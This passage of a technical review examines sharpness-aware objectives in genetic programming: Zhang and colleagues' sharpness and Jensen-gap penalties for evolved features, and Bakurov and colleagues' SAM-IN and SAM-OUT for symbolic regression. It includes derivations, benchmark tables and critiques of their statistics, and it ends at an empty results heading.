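The algorithm uses both error and sharpness to decide which candidates survive. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A candidate with error 0.30 and sharpness 0.05 dominates one with error 0.35 and sharpness 0.06, but not one with error 0.50 and sharpness 0.01, because the latter has lower sharpness. NSGA-II, a standard selection method, prefers candidates that no other dominates. When candidates tie on dominance, it prefers those with few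 close neighbours, which keeps a range of trade-offs between error and sharpness in the population.

To make predictions on new data, the program uses the candidate with the lowest sum of leave-one-out error and sharpness in the whole run. This sum is close to SAM's objective. If the first term were the ordinary training error, adding each example's worst rise in error under noise would give that example's worst error under noise.

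### Does noise on outputs equal noise on weights?

Zhang and colleagues connect their method to neural networks with a theorem about a single layer that computes g(w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k), where g is any activation function. According to the theorem, adding noise to each weight in proportion to the weight has the same effect as adding noise to each input in proportion to the input. The proof moves the noise from one factor to the other:

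(wᵢ + wᵢε) · xᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ + xᵢε)

For instance, with a weight of 2 and an input of 3, raising either one by 10 per cent raises their product from 6 to 6.6. Each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the researchers conclude that perturbing the outputs of subtrees is a reasonable substitute for perturbing weights.

The theorem holds for one neuron and one example, but input noise and weight noise are not equivalent for a whole layer, because its neurons share inputs. Suppose two neurons both receive x = 1 with a weight of 1, and the network outputs the difference between them. Noise on the input changes both neurons equally, so the difference stays at zero. Independent noise on each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.3, gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.42.

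The paper's numerical check found similar output distributions under both kinds of noise, but it was unlikely to reveal this problem because it used a network with 2,000 hidden neurons and random weights. When weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, noise on a shared input pushes some neurons up and others down, almost independently. Training can give neurons similar weights, and shared noise would then matter much more.

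The theorem also considers only one example at a time. In a network, one draw of noise changes a weight for the whole training set, whereas noise on a subtree's outputs can differ from example to example. This difference has no effect on average on the measure that takes the worst rise per example, because that measure treats each example separately, but it does affect the worst run over the batch, where separate draws cancel out.

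The last difficulty is that formulas such as max(x₁, x₂) contain no weights. One could put a weight of 1 on every connection in a tree, which leaves the formula's output unchanged, and treat noise on the outputs as noise on these weights. But evolution changes the formula's structure and never adjusts these weights, so the PAC-Bayes bound would have to account for the choice of structure through a prior over formulas. The paper leaves the bound's distance term for future work, so the bound motivates the method but gives no guarantee for the evolved features.

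### Results on 58 datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 58 real-world regression datasets from a public collection. They repeated each experiment 30 times, each time training on 100 randomly drawn examples and testing on the rest, except that they split smaller datasets in half. The scores are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

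They compared the sharpness objective with standard GP, which minimises only the leave-one-out error, and with six other second objectives:

- **Tree size** penalises the number of nodes.
- **Tikhonov regularisation** penalises large outputs.
- **Grand complexity** combines tree size and Tikhonov regularisation.
- **Distance correlation** rewards models whose outputs are far apart when the inputs are far apart.
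- **Residual correlation** penalises errors that still depend on important variables, and the use of unimportant ones.
- **Rademacher complexity** penalises features that can also fit the labels after random changes of sign.

The table gives the number of datasets on which the sharpness objective was significantly better and worse. Smaller trees count as better.

| Compared with | Test R²: better / worse | Training R²: better / worse | Tree size: better / worse |
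|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GP | 36 / 6 | 0 / 54 | 52 / 0 |
| Tree size | 32 / 3 | 18 / 21 | 7 / 41 |
| Grand complexity | 37 / 1 | 27 / 7 | 10 / 34 |
| Distance correlation | 41 / 1 | 25 / 15 | 44 / 8 |
| Residual correlation | 41 / 4 | 27 / 13 | 15 / 26 |
| Tikhonov regularisation | 50 / 0 | 32 / 13 | 46 / 1 |
| Rademacher complexity | 51 / 0 | 47 / 4 | 24 / 15 |

Compared with standard GP, the sharpness objective gave a worse fit to the training data on 54 datasets but better predictions on 36, which is clear evidence of less overfitting. For example, on one dataset standard GP evolved features with one sine nested inside another and scored 0.22 in training but 0.0 on the test data. The features evolved for low sharpness were simpler and scored 0.16 in training and 0.18 on the test data.

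The trees were also smaller than those of standard GP on 52 datasets, although the objective does not include size. Noise enters at every subtree, so longer formulas often accumulate more of it, and the sharpness objective may partly penalise length. That cannot be the whole explanation, because penalising size directly gave smaller trees on 41 datasets but better test accuracy on only 3.

The comparison with tree size is also the most informative of the six, because the two methods fitted the training data about equally well. The difference in test accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from one penalty being too strong. Several of the other methods fitted much less well. Rademacher complexity, for instance, gave a lower training score than the sharpness objective on 47 datasets, so its poor test results may reflect underfitting.

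The 58 datasets appear to include two duplicates, since two pairs have identical scores to six decimal places for all seven algorithms listed in the paper's detailed results. Having only 56 distinct datasets would hardly affect the conclusions.

Evolution with the sharpness objective took about three times as long as standard GP, with a median training time of 1,036 seconds. Storing the noisy outputs of trees the program had already seen reduced the median from 1,893 seconds. The researchers gave every method the same number of generations rather than the same running time, arguing that more generations would not cure overfitting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested this argument with a related penalty in *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression*. Standard GP still did worse on most datasets with the same running time.

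### Noisy labels and other algorithms

SAM's largest gains on image classifiers came when the training labels were noisy, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the sharpness objective with label noise. They took the 36 datasets with at most 2,000 examples, trained on 80 per cent of each, and added Gaussian noise to the training labels with a standard deviation of 1, equal to that of the standardised labels themselves. The sharpness objective did better than standard GP on 31 datasets and better than penalising tree size on 21, and it was not significantly worse on any. The method's benefit therefore isn't limited to training sets of 100 examples.

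They also compared the evolved features with nine other machine-learning algorithms, whose settings they tuned by cross-validation on the training data. The evolved features had a higher average test score than XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, on 52 of the 58 datasets. They beat random forests, which average many decision trees, on 36. An ensemble of the 100 best candidates from each run did significantly better than a single candidate. These results show that the whole system is competitive when data are scarce, but they are weak evidence about the effect of sharpness, since the other algorithms differ from the system in almost every respect.

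### Separating sharpness from its companions

The system that produced these results has three other components that could improve its test scores. Attributing the gains to the sharpness objective requires knowing which of these components the competing GP methods also had.

**Bounded prediction** limits the model's outputs to the range of the training labels. If the labels lie between 10 and 50, the model outputs 50 whenever its formula gives a higher number. This significantly improved test accuracy on 7 datasets and lowered it on none. All the competing GP methods used it too, so it does not explain the difference.

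**The sharpness reduction layer** changes how a finished model computes its features. The program stores the values each subtree produced on the training data. For a new example, it replaces the subtree's output with the nearest stored value. If the stored values are 1, 2 and 4, an output of 2.7 becomes 2. This prevents the features from taking extreme values on new data, but it also makes them change in steps. The layer raised test R² by more than 0.01 on 14 datasets and lowered it by more than 0.01 on 6.

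The paper doesn't make clear whether the competing methods had this layer. It says that they follow the same framework and differ only in their second objective, which suggests that they did, but it then specifies that they received bounded predictions and doesn't mention the layer. If they lacked it, the layer could account for some of the full system's advantage over standard GP, though probably not most of it, because the layer helped on far fewer datasets than the 36 on which the full system won, even counting small gains that may not be significant.

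The layer also makes the models harder to interpret than their size suggests. To reproduce a prediction, a user needs the stored values for every subtree as well as the formula. With 100 training examples, each subtree can have a list of 100 values, yet the paper counts each list as a single node.

The rule for choosing the final model did differ. The program with the sharpness objective picks the candidate with the lowest sum of error and sharpness, which makes sense because both are squared errors on the same scale. Tree size and the other penalties have different units, so for those methods the researchers first rescaled each objective from 0 for the best candidate on the trade-off front to 1 for the worst, then chose the candidate with the lowest sum.

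The two rules can choose different models from the same candidates:

| Candidate | Error | Penalty | Plain sum | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The plain sum selects A, while rescaling selects B, which has a higher error. Rescaling gives the penalty as much influence as the error, even when the penalty varies over a range that hardly matters for prediction. This could explain why several of the competing methods underfitted. In *Improving Generalization of Evolutionary Feature Construction with Minimal Complexity Knee Points*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call how to choose from the front a "key issue" and propose another rule, comparing it with eight existing ones.

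The results against the six other penalties therefore reflect both the penalty and the selection rule. Also applying the rescaled rule to the sharpness objective would have separated the two effects. The comparison with standard GP avoids this problem because standard GP has only one objective and keeps the candidate with the lowest error. If standard GP also had the reduction layer, the comparison is a fairly direct test of adding sharpness.

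### Changing only the noise

The best evidence for the sharpness objective comes from experiments that changed only how it was computed. The table gives the number of datasets on which the standard settings had significantly better and worse test accuracy than each alternative.

| Standard setting | Alternative | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 noisy runs | 1 run | 26 | 5 |
| 10 noisy runs | 5 runs | 9 | 2 |
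| 10 noisy runs | 20 runs | 3 | 1 |
| Noise of 0.3 | Noise of 0.1 | 24 | 5 |
| Noise of 0.3 | Noise of 0.5 | 15 | 6 |
| Noise proportional to each value | Noise proportional to the subtree's spread | 12 | 4 |
| Noise proportional to each value | The same noise for all values | 12 | 5 |

As the noise approaches zero, so does the measured sharpness, leaving only the leave-one-out error to guide the search. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.3 improved results on 24 datasets and worsened them on 5. The reduction layer, bounded predictions and selection rule were the same at both settings, so the sharpness objective contributes to the gains. Too much noise worsens results, as does too large a perturbation radius in SAM.

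More runs give a better estimate of sharpness, but they also make the penalty stronger, because the largest of ten random rises is usually larger than a single one. Either effect could explain why ten runs work better than one.

Proportional noise worked best, even though it perturbs examples unevenly. An output of zero receives no noise, and on standardised data zero is the average value of a variable. An example with average values in every variable is therefore hardly perturbed at first, while an unusual one is perturbed strongly.

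All these comparisons used test scores on the same 58 datasets as the main experiment. If the researchers used these scores to choose ten runs and noise of 0.3, the main results are slightly too favourable. For a new dataset, they recommend starting with 0.3 and using cross-validation on the training data to find the best value.

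## Formula trees with noise on inputs or outputs

Zhang and colleagues perturbed every subtree of their features, which takes a lot of computation. Bakurov, Haut and Banzhaf (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Genetic Programming*, proposed two methods that need less computation for symbolic regression, in which GP evolves a single formula to predict a number. SAM-IN adds noise to the inputs and constants at the leaves of the tree, and SAM-OUT adds it to the tree's outputs.

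### Noise on inputs and constants

Bakurov and colleagues reason that noise at the leaves will spread through the whole tree anyway, and that a formula in use encounters noise only in its inputs. In each generation, SAM-IN works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of 10, 20 or 50 training examples and copy it.
2. Add a random number between −εσ and εσ to every input in the copy, where σ is the standard deviation of that variable. Leave the labels unchanged.
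3. Copy each formula and add a random number between −ε and ε to each of its constants.
4. Compute the fitness of the original formula on the original sample and of the noisy formula on the noisy sample. The sharpness is the absolute difference between the two.

The researchers tried noise levels of ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They give an example of two formulas with similar training accuracy. One has a smooth surface and a sharpness of 0.007, while the other is unstable between the training points and has a sharpness of 0.044.

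Every occurrence of a variable receives the same noise, so x · x and square(x) have the same sharpness. Their sharpness differed when each subtree received its own noise. Constants still cause a rescaling problem, because the noise does not depend on their size. For example, sin(5x) and sin(x/0.2) are the same function, but with ε = 0.1, the multiplier of x ranges from 4.9 to 5.1 in the first version and from 3.3 to 10 in the second.

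### Input noise as a smoothness penalty

Researchers were adding noise to the inputs of neural networks long before SAM. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out its effect when the noise is small. For a model f with one input and noise ξ with mean 0 and variance η², the average squared error is about

(f(x) − y)² + η² · [ f′(x)² + (f(x) − y) · f″(x) ]

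where f′ is the slope of the model and f″ its curvature, both with respect to the input. The curvature term can be negative, but Bishop shows that it drops out at the minimum if the model is flexible enough and the dataset large. The model then predicts the average label at each x, so errors above and below it cancel. Training with noise therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the squared slope. With uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, η² is 0.0033, so a slope of 1 adds 0.0033 to the error and a slope of 10 adds 0.33. Nothing in the argument is specific to neural networks, so it also applies to formulas.

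SAM-IN uses a single draw of noise instead of an average. The noise also changes each squared error by about 2(f(x) − y) · f′(x) · ξ, which averages to zero over many draws but not in one. Suppose the slope is 1 and the error on each of ten examples is 0.5 in size. With noise between −0.1 and 0.1, this term typically changes the mean squared error by 0.018, over five times the slope penalty of 0.0033. With mild noise, SAM-IN therefore depends on the formula's current errors as well as its slope.

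Taking the absolute value also means that a formula counts as sharp if the noise improves its fitness, and that a rise in error on some examples can cancel a fall on others. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty on the squared change in each prediction, which avoids both problems.

SAM-IN keeps the labels the same when it moves the inputs, so it also penalises steepness where the true relationship is steep. This is sometimes useful. Bakurov and colleagues evolved a formula from a few points on the Ackley function, a bowl covered in small ripples. With SAM-IN, the formula produced a smooth bowl with its lowest point in the right place, so the minimum would be easier to find than on the real function.

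### From smooth inputs to flat weights

SAM trains models to tolerate changes in their weights, while input noise trains them to tolerate changes in the data. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, connect the two kinds of tolerance. As with the single neuron in the previous section, changing a weight can have the same effect as changing its input. For example, in the model f(x) = w · x with w = 2 and x = 4, raising w by 0.05 increases the output by 0.2, and so does raising x by 0.1. If the loss at this point stays low whenever the input moves by up to 0.1, it also stays low for this change in the weight.

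Yoo and Yoon prove a general version for small changes, in which the input change that matches a given weight change depends on how strongly the output responds to each. They conclude that data augmentation promotes flat minima if it produces variants all around each training example. More exactly, the least flat solution that fits the augmented data perfectly is at least as flat as the least flat solution that fits the original data perfectly.

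The guarantee weakens as the model becomes smoother. If w were 0.02 instead of 2, the same weight change would correspond to moving the input at x = 4 by 10 instead of 0.1. Low loss within 0.1 of each input would then be little evidence that the loss stays low when the weight changes.

Yoo and Yoon trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five kinds of augmentation. Three of them (AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix) produce some images very close to the originals, and all three gave flatter solutions than ordinary training on each of three flatness measures. The other two produce almost no close variants, and both gave sharper solutions on at least one measure. One of these two, StyleAug, changes the style of an image and raised one sharpness measure from 9.0 to 42.8 on CIFAR-100. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that augmentation made their ResNets much sharper, but they used different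 measures, so whether augmentation flattens a network depends partly on the measure used.

For evolved formulas, the connection holds only to the extent that they have adjustable constants. The formula x₁ · x₂ has none, so it has no weights whose loss surface could be flat. On such a formula, SAM-IN measures only sensitivity to the inputs.

### Noise on the outputs

SAM-OUT starts from the list of the formula's outputs on the training inputs, known as its semantics. It makes 10, 20 or 50 copies of this list and adds independent noise to every entry, drawn uniformly from the range −ε to ε and multiplied by the standard deviation of the outputs. The sharpness is the variance of the copies' fitness values. GP has already computed the outputs to score the formula, so SAM-OUT doesn't have to run the formula again.

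Bakurov and colleagues base this on geometric semantic mutation, an operator that changes a formula so that each output moves by a limited amount. The noisy lists stand in for the outputs of the mutated formulas. But a real mutant is itself a formula, so its outputs usually shift in similar ways for similar inputs. Independent noise lacks this pattern and largely averages out over the training set.

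What this variance measures is easiest to see when fitness is the mean squared error. Suppose the formula's error on example i is rᵢ and the noise uᵢ lies between −a and a. The squared error becomes

(rᵢ + uᵢ)² = rᵢ² + 2rᵢuᵢ + uᵢ²

The first term is fixed. Uniform noise has variance a²/3, so the second term has variance (4/3)·rᵢ²a². The third has variance a⁴/5 − a⁴/9 = (4/45)·a⁴. The second and third terms are uncorrelated, because uᵢ³ averages to zero. Over n training examples, the result is

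variance of fitness = (1/n²) · sum of [ (4/3)·rᵢ²a² + (4/45)·a⁴ ]

This variance depends on the formula only through its training errors and, through a, the spread of its outputs. With a = 0.1 and a mean squared error of 0.2, the part that depends on the errors is 300 times as large as the other part. Minimising the variance therefore mostly means reducing the training error, which GP already does, or making the outputs more nearly constant.

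SAM-OUT's sharpness does not depend on how the formula behaves between the training points. For example, x and x + 10·sin(πx) give the same outputs at every whole number. If the training inputs are whole numbers, SAM-OUT assigns both formulas the same sharpness, apart from random differences in the sampled noise. SAM-IN can assign them different sharpness, because moving the input from 2 to 2.1 changes the first output from 2 to 2.1 and the second from 2 to about 5.2.

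### The effect of using R²

The experiments used R² as fitness instead of squared error. Bakurov and colleagues point out that this makes SAM-OUT different from the older technique of adding noise to the labels. In a worked example, adding noise to the predictions or subtracting it from the labels gives the same root mean squared error, 2.831, but R² is 0.817 with the noisy predictions and 0.294 with the noisy labels.

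The R² here appears to be the squared correlation between outputs and labels. The more common definition, one minus the ratio of mean squared error to label variance, does not fit the reported figures. Without noise, the root mean squared error is 1.957 and R² is 0.847, so the common definition would give an R² of 0.68 for an error of 2.831.

With a squared correlation, SAM-OUT depends on even less. Rescale the outputs and labels to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let R be their correlation and eᵢ the part of label i that a straight line through the outputs leaves unexplained. Small noise uᵢ then changes R² by about (2R/n) · (sum of uᵢeᵢ). The noise has variance ε²/3, and the average of eᵢ² is 1 − R². The variance is therefore

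variance of fitness ≈ (4ε²/3n) · R² · (1 − R²)

For a given dataset and noise level, a formula's sharpness depends only on its training R². With larger noise, the expression for sharpness is longer, but in a large training set it still depends only on R², ε and n. SAM-OUT therefore adds no information about the formula beyond its fitness.

Preferring low sharpness can also favour a worse fit. The product R²(1 − R²) is greatest at R² = 0.5 and equal at 0.1 and 0.9, so lower sharpness means a better fit among formulas with R² above 0.5 but a worse fit among those below it. A formula unrelated to the labels has almost no sharpness. With 20 noisy copies, the sharpness estimate is typically off by about a third, whereas the true sharpness of formulas with R² of 0.80 and 0.81 differs by only 4 per cent.

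### Two tournaments in random order

Bakurov and colleagues combine fitness and sharpness using double tournament selection, in which several small groups of randomly chosen candidates compete on one criterion and the winners then compete on the other. The method comes from research on bloat, the tendency of GP trees to grow without predicting better. In *Fighting Bloat with Nonparametric Parsimony Pressure*, Luke and Panait (2002) wanted selection to consider both size and fitness without combining them in a weighted sum.

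Bakurov and colleagues used tournament sizes of 6 and 3, so the winners of three groups of six would compete in the final. A random draw determines whether fitness or sharpness comes first. The first round is stricter. If the two criteria are unrelated, the selected parent ranks on average in the top 14 per cent for fitness when fitness comes first, and in the top 25 per cent when it comes second. According to *Source code for surrogate.selection.selDoubleTournament*, which implements the tree-size version of this method, the order makes no significant difference in most cases. But its size round compares at most two candidates, so it is much less strict than either round here.

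Adding any second criterion in this way weakens selection for fitness. If both rounds selected for fitness, the parent would rank in the top 5 per cent on average. A difference between SAM and standard GP could therefore come from weaker selection rather than sharpness.

### Eight regression problems

Bakurov and colleagues compared standard GP with 12 settings of each method (four noise levels and three values for the number of samples or copies). They did 60 runs of each, with different splits into training and test data, and each run evolved a population of 100 formulas for 50 generations. Four problems used real datasets of 442 to 1,005 examples, covering Boston house prices, the heating needs of buildings, diabetes progression and concrete strength. The other four each used 100 points from a standard test function of two variables, with half the points used for training.

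The table compares the test fitness of the best formula, averaged over the runs, with that of standard GP.

| Problem | Type | SAM-IN | SAM-OUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Real | Similar | Better |
| Heating | Real | Worse | Better |
| Diabetes | Real | Similar | Similar |
| Concrete | Real | Similar | Worse |
| Rastrigin | Synthetic | Better | Worse |
| Levy | Synthetic | Similar | Worse |
| Ackley | Synthetic | Worse | Worse |
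| Rosenbrock | Synthetic | Worse | Worse |

On the real problems, neither SAM method was clearly better or worse than standard GP. On the synthetic ones, standard GP usually did better, and its population's average fitness was also higher. The plots behind these comparisons show each method's recommended setting and, for each problem, the one of the 12 settings with the best test result. Choosing a setting by its test result favours SAM, so standard GP's lead on the synthetic problems is more convincing than SAM-OUT's lead on Boston and Heating.

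That lead may arise because the synthetic labels contain no noise, so fitting them closely does less harm. This explanation suits Rosenbrock, a smooth function with steep walls, better than Ackley. The Ackley data have about one training point per 9-by-9-unit square, while the ripples repeat every unit. No method can learn the ripples from so few points without guessing the exact formula, so a preference for smooth surfaces should have done little harm there.

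Another possible reason for SAM-OUT is that selection for low sharpness favoured worse formulas. This would follow from the expression R²(1 − R²) if most formulas for the synthetic functions had an R² below 0.5.

### Are the differences in rank more than chance?

Bakurov and colleagues also ranked the settings by test fitness on each of the eight problems and averaged the ranks, where higher is better. Standard GP averages 7.38. The best SAM-IN setting (ε = 0.1 with a sample of 10) averages 9.88, and the best SAM-OUT setting (ε = 0.1 with 20 copies) averages 8.50. Bakurov and colleagues recommend these two settings and conclude that SAM-IN ranks above SAM-OUT.

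The table does not support that comparison. The 12 ranks for SAM-IN and the one for standard GP add up to 91, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 13. The 12 ranks for SAM-OUT add up to 78, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 12, so the researchers seem to have ranked the SAM-OUT settings only against each other. (The sum would also be 78 if standard GP had come first on all eight problems, but the results for Boston and Heating contradict that.) If so, the average rank for SAM-OUT has to be 6.5 however well it performs, and its ranks are not comparable with those of SAM-IN or standard GP.

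Standard GP is ranked together with the 12 SAM-IN settings, four of which rank above it and eight below. If all 13 were equally good, the best average rank over eight problems would still be about 9.2 by chance, not far below the 9.88 of the best SAM-IN setting. The same calculation for SAM-OUT gives 8.5, which equals the observed value. A Friedman test, which checks whether ranks differ by more than chance, gives p ≈ 0.17 for SAM-IN with standard GP and p ≈ 0.56 for SAM-OUT.

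The ranks also change erratically with the settings. At ε = 0.2, SAM-IN ranks 8.63 with a sample of 10, 3.75 with 20 and 8.00 with 50. The settings should hardly matter for SAM-OUT, according to the expression above, because changing ε multiplies every formula's sharpness by nearly the same factor, which leaves the formulas' order in a tournament unchanged, and more copies only make the estimate more precise.

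The recommended settings therefore have little support. Bakurov and colleagues chose them by test rank and then plotted the results on the same problems, so the curves for these settings are also slightly too favourable.

### Smaller trees with less redundant code

The clearest result is that both methods usually produced notably smaller trees than standard GP, and less of their code was redundant. Redundant code, such as (x₂ − x₂) in x₁ + (x₂ − x₂), has no effect on the outputs. The researchers measured it by counting how many nodes disappeared when they removed it. SAM-OUT generally gave the smallest trees, except on Boston, where its trees were larger than those of standard GP but still less redundant.

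The experiments had no limit on tree depth, so that bloat would show fully. Most GP systems do limit depth, and the reduction would probably be smaller there. The experiments also did not compare the methods with a direct penalty on size.

SAM-OUT cannot have reduced redundancy by penalising it, because its sharpness depends only on the outputs, which redundant code does not affect. SAM-IN can penalise redundant constants, since the two constants in 0.5 − 0.5 receive separate noise, but x₂ − x₂ stays at zero under any noise. The double tournament is a more likely cause, because trees tend to grow under selection for fitness and both methods weaken that selection. If trees shrank just as much when a random number replaced sharpness in the tournament, sharpness would not be the reason.

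Smaller trees are easier to read, and in theory they should also generalise better. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, prove that with high probability the test loss of a formula exceeds its training loss by at most the sum of two main terms, plus a small one for the confidence level:

- **Constant fitting:** R · G · √(s/n), where s is the largest size allowed for a tree, R limits the size of the constants, and G is the most that the output can change per unit of change in them.
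- **Structure selection:** B · √(log N/n), where B is the largest possible output and N is the number of different trees within the limits on size and depth.

Each term also has a fixed multiplier. Noise on the constants, as in SAM-IN, gives a rough local estimate of the sensitivity G. Formulas such as exp(exp(c·x)) have a high G, while sin(c₁x) + c₂x is more stable. Since log N grows roughly in proportion to s, halving the size limit would reduce both terms by about 30 per cent.

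The bound does not cover Bakurov and colleagues' experiments, because they set no limit on tree size. Even with a limit of 50 nodes, it would guarantee little for the Boston data. With 12 functions, 13 variables and 354 training examples, √(log N/n) is about 0.65 before applying B and the fixed multiplier, and the loss cannot exceed 1.

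## The Jensen-gap penalty on evolved features

The sharpness objective for evolved features and SAM-IN both tend to penalise steep responses, even where the true relationship is steep. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who devised the sharpness objective, published the Jensen-gap penalty, which penalises only how far a model's response to its inputs departs from a straight line, however steep that line is.

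### Loss on points near the data

The method starts from vicinal risk, the average loss on synthetic points near the training examples. In *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, Chapelle, Weston and colleagues proposed minimising this risk instead of the loss on the training examples themselves. In the simplest version, each synthetic point is a training input plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², with the original label. Bishop's slope penalty is then exact for a linear model with weights w, because the vicinal risk equals the training loss plus σ²‖w‖². Minimising this sum is known as ridge regression.

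This penalty shrinks even a correct slope towards zero. If the true relationship is y = 3x and the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the slope that minimises the vicinal risk is 3/(1 + σ²). This is 2.97 for σ = 0.1 and 2.4 for σ = 0.5.

Mixup creates synthetic points differently. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blended random pairs of training examples, using a random number λ between 0 and 1:

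new x = λ·xᵢ + (1 − λ)·xⱼ

new y = λ·yᵢ + (1 − λ)·yⱼ

Mixup can combine the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) into a new example halfway between them, (1.5, 4.5). The aim was to make networks behave linearly between training examples instead of oscillating. On CIFAR-100, mixup reduced the test error of a ResNet-18 from 25.6 to 21.1 per cent.

Mixup does not flatten a correct straight line, because the label moves with the input. In *On Mixup Regularization*, Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) show that mixup adds noise to the inputs and correlated noise to the labels. Their formulas imply that, for a line fitted by least squares, mixup multiplies the variance of the inputs and their covariance with the labels by the same factor. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so it stays at 3.

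### Two bounds and two penalties

The 2026 study splits each kind of vicinal risk into training loss and a penalty. For noisy inputs, let a = y − f(x) be the model's error on a training example and b = f(x) − f(x + ε) the change in its prediction when noise ε moves the input. The bound takes two lines:

(y − f(x + ε))² = (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

2ab ≤ a² + b², because (a − b)² is never negative

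Therefore

(y − f(x + ε))² ≤ 2·(y − f(x))² + 2·(f(x) − f(x + ε))²

The last squared difference is the finite-difference penalty, b², where b is the change in the model's prediction. It is close to sharpness, the rise in loss, which is (a + b)² − a² = 2ab + b², where a is the model's original error. The two are equal when the model fits the example exactly, but otherwise they can differ. If the right answer is 10 and noise moves the prediction from 9 to 9.5, the loss falls from 1 to 0.25, so sharpness is −0.75, while the finite-difference penalty is 0.25.

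For blended pairs, the error at the new point is a blend of the two training errors plus a gap g:

g = λ·f(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)·f(xⱼ) − f(new x)

A similar argument with three terms gives

(new y − f(new x))² ≤ 3λ²·(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + 3(1 − λ)²·(yⱼ − f(xⱼ))² + 3g²

The researchers call g the vicinal Jensen gap. It is the vertical distance between the model's curve and the straight line joining its predictions at the two examples. The name refers to Jensen's inequality, which implies that this line never lies below a convex curve.

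The table compares the two penalties for a shift of 0.1 from x = 0.5 and for the midpoint between x = 0 and x = 1.

| Model | Finite-difference penalty | Squared Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 3x | 0.09 | 0 |
| f(x) = 30x | 9 | 0 |
| f(x) = x² | 0.0121 | 0.0625 |

For x², the line joining the predictions at 0 and 1 has height 0.5 at the midpoint and the curve has height 0.25, so the gap is 0.25. The Jensen gap is zero for any straight line, so it penalises x² more than 3x. The finite-difference penalty is larger for 3x than for x², and is zero only for a constant function.

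Both bounds limit the loss on synthetic points, not on test data, so they are useful only if new data resemble the synthetic points. They are also too loose to determine how heavily to weight the penalty. For example, when noise doesn't change the prediction, the first bound is twice the true loss.

Both penalties depend only on the function that a formula computes, whereas the 2024 sharpness objective also depends on how the formula is written. The Jensen gap compares the model's predictions with each other, not with the labels, so it doesn't measure a rise in training loss and is not a form of sharpness as defined here.

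### From blended points to a second objective

The evolutionary loop is nearly the same as for the sharpness objective, but with the new penalty as the second objective. The program computes it as follows:

1. For each training example, draw ten partners, with a preference for those with similar labels.
2. Blend the example with each partner, using values of λ that average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.11.
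3. Compute the candidate's features at the blended points and apply its linear model without refitting it.
4. Record the largest of the ten squared gaps for each example, and average these over the examples.

The program tests all candidates on the same blended points, so none gets an easier set by luck. Since the program fits the linear model before it computes the penalty, the penalty can't change the coefficients directly and only affects which features survive.

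The preference for similar labels comes from *C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which points out that blending arbitrary pairs in regression can produce badly wrong labels, for instance when predicting an object's orientation from an image. The 2026 method selects a partner with probability proportional to e^(−0.5·(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). This weight is 1 for equal labels, 0.61 for labels that differ by 1, and 0.01 for labels that differ by 3.

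### Rejecting unrealistic points

The Jensen gap penalises a model for curvature even when the curve is correct, just as the finite-difference penalty penalises a correct slope. If the true relationship is y = x², the perfect model still has a squared gap of 0.0625 at the midpoint between 0 and 1. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which training on blended points moves a model away from the solution that ordinary training finds.

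Choosing partners with similar labels does not always help. With the examples (1, 1), (2, 5) and (3, 1), the first and third have the same label, but their midpoint, (2, 1), conflicts with the second. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (2018) calls such conflicts manifold intrusion.

To detect them, the 2026 method trains a second model, Extra Trees, on the original data. Extra Trees averages many decision trees with partly random splits. The program accepts a blended point only if the trees' prediction there is within a set distance of the straight line between the two ends. That distance is 5 per cent of the difference between the ends' values. For x² between 0 and 1, the line's value at the midpoint is 0.5, so the accepted range is 0.45 to 0.55. Accurate trees would predict about 0.25, so the program would discard the point and draw another. After every ten failures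 it moves the blends closer to the original example, and after 100 attempts it keeps whatever it has.

With this check, test scores improved significantly on 6 datasets and fell on 2, while training scores improved on 16 and fell on none. The researchers conclude that removing wrong points lets the model fit real patterns that the penalty would otherwise suppress. But the check may also reject many harmless points. The permitted range is proportional to the difference between the two ends, so it is narrow for the similar pairs that the method favours. If the ends are 2.0 and 2.1, the trees must agree with the line to within 0.005. Repeated rejections push the blends towards the original example, where the gap is small, so some of the improvement in fit could come from a weaker penalty.

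### Setting the strength from the noise

The program also uses Extra Trees to estimate how noisy a dataset is. It computes their R² by five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four-fifths of the training data, predicting the rest, and repeating this until it has predicted every example. The final model is the candidate with the lowest value of

leave-one-out error + τ · penalty

where τ is 1 if the trees' R² is at least 0.5, and 10 otherwise. Suppose candidate A has an error of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.02, and candidate B has 0.65 and 0.01. With τ = 1, the totals are 0.62 and 0.66, so A wins. With τ = 10, they are 0.80 and 0.75, so B wins. A low R² also turns off the check for unrealistic points, because the trees are then an unreliable guide.

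The weight τ doesn't affect which candidates survive each generation, because that step compares error and penalty separately. Even so, adapting τ significantly improved test scores on 12 datasets and worsened them on only one. The estimate cannot distinguish noisy labels from a complicated relationship that the trees fail to learn from 100 examples. In the second case, a stronger penalty on curvature could make the fit worse.

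### Results on 58 datasets

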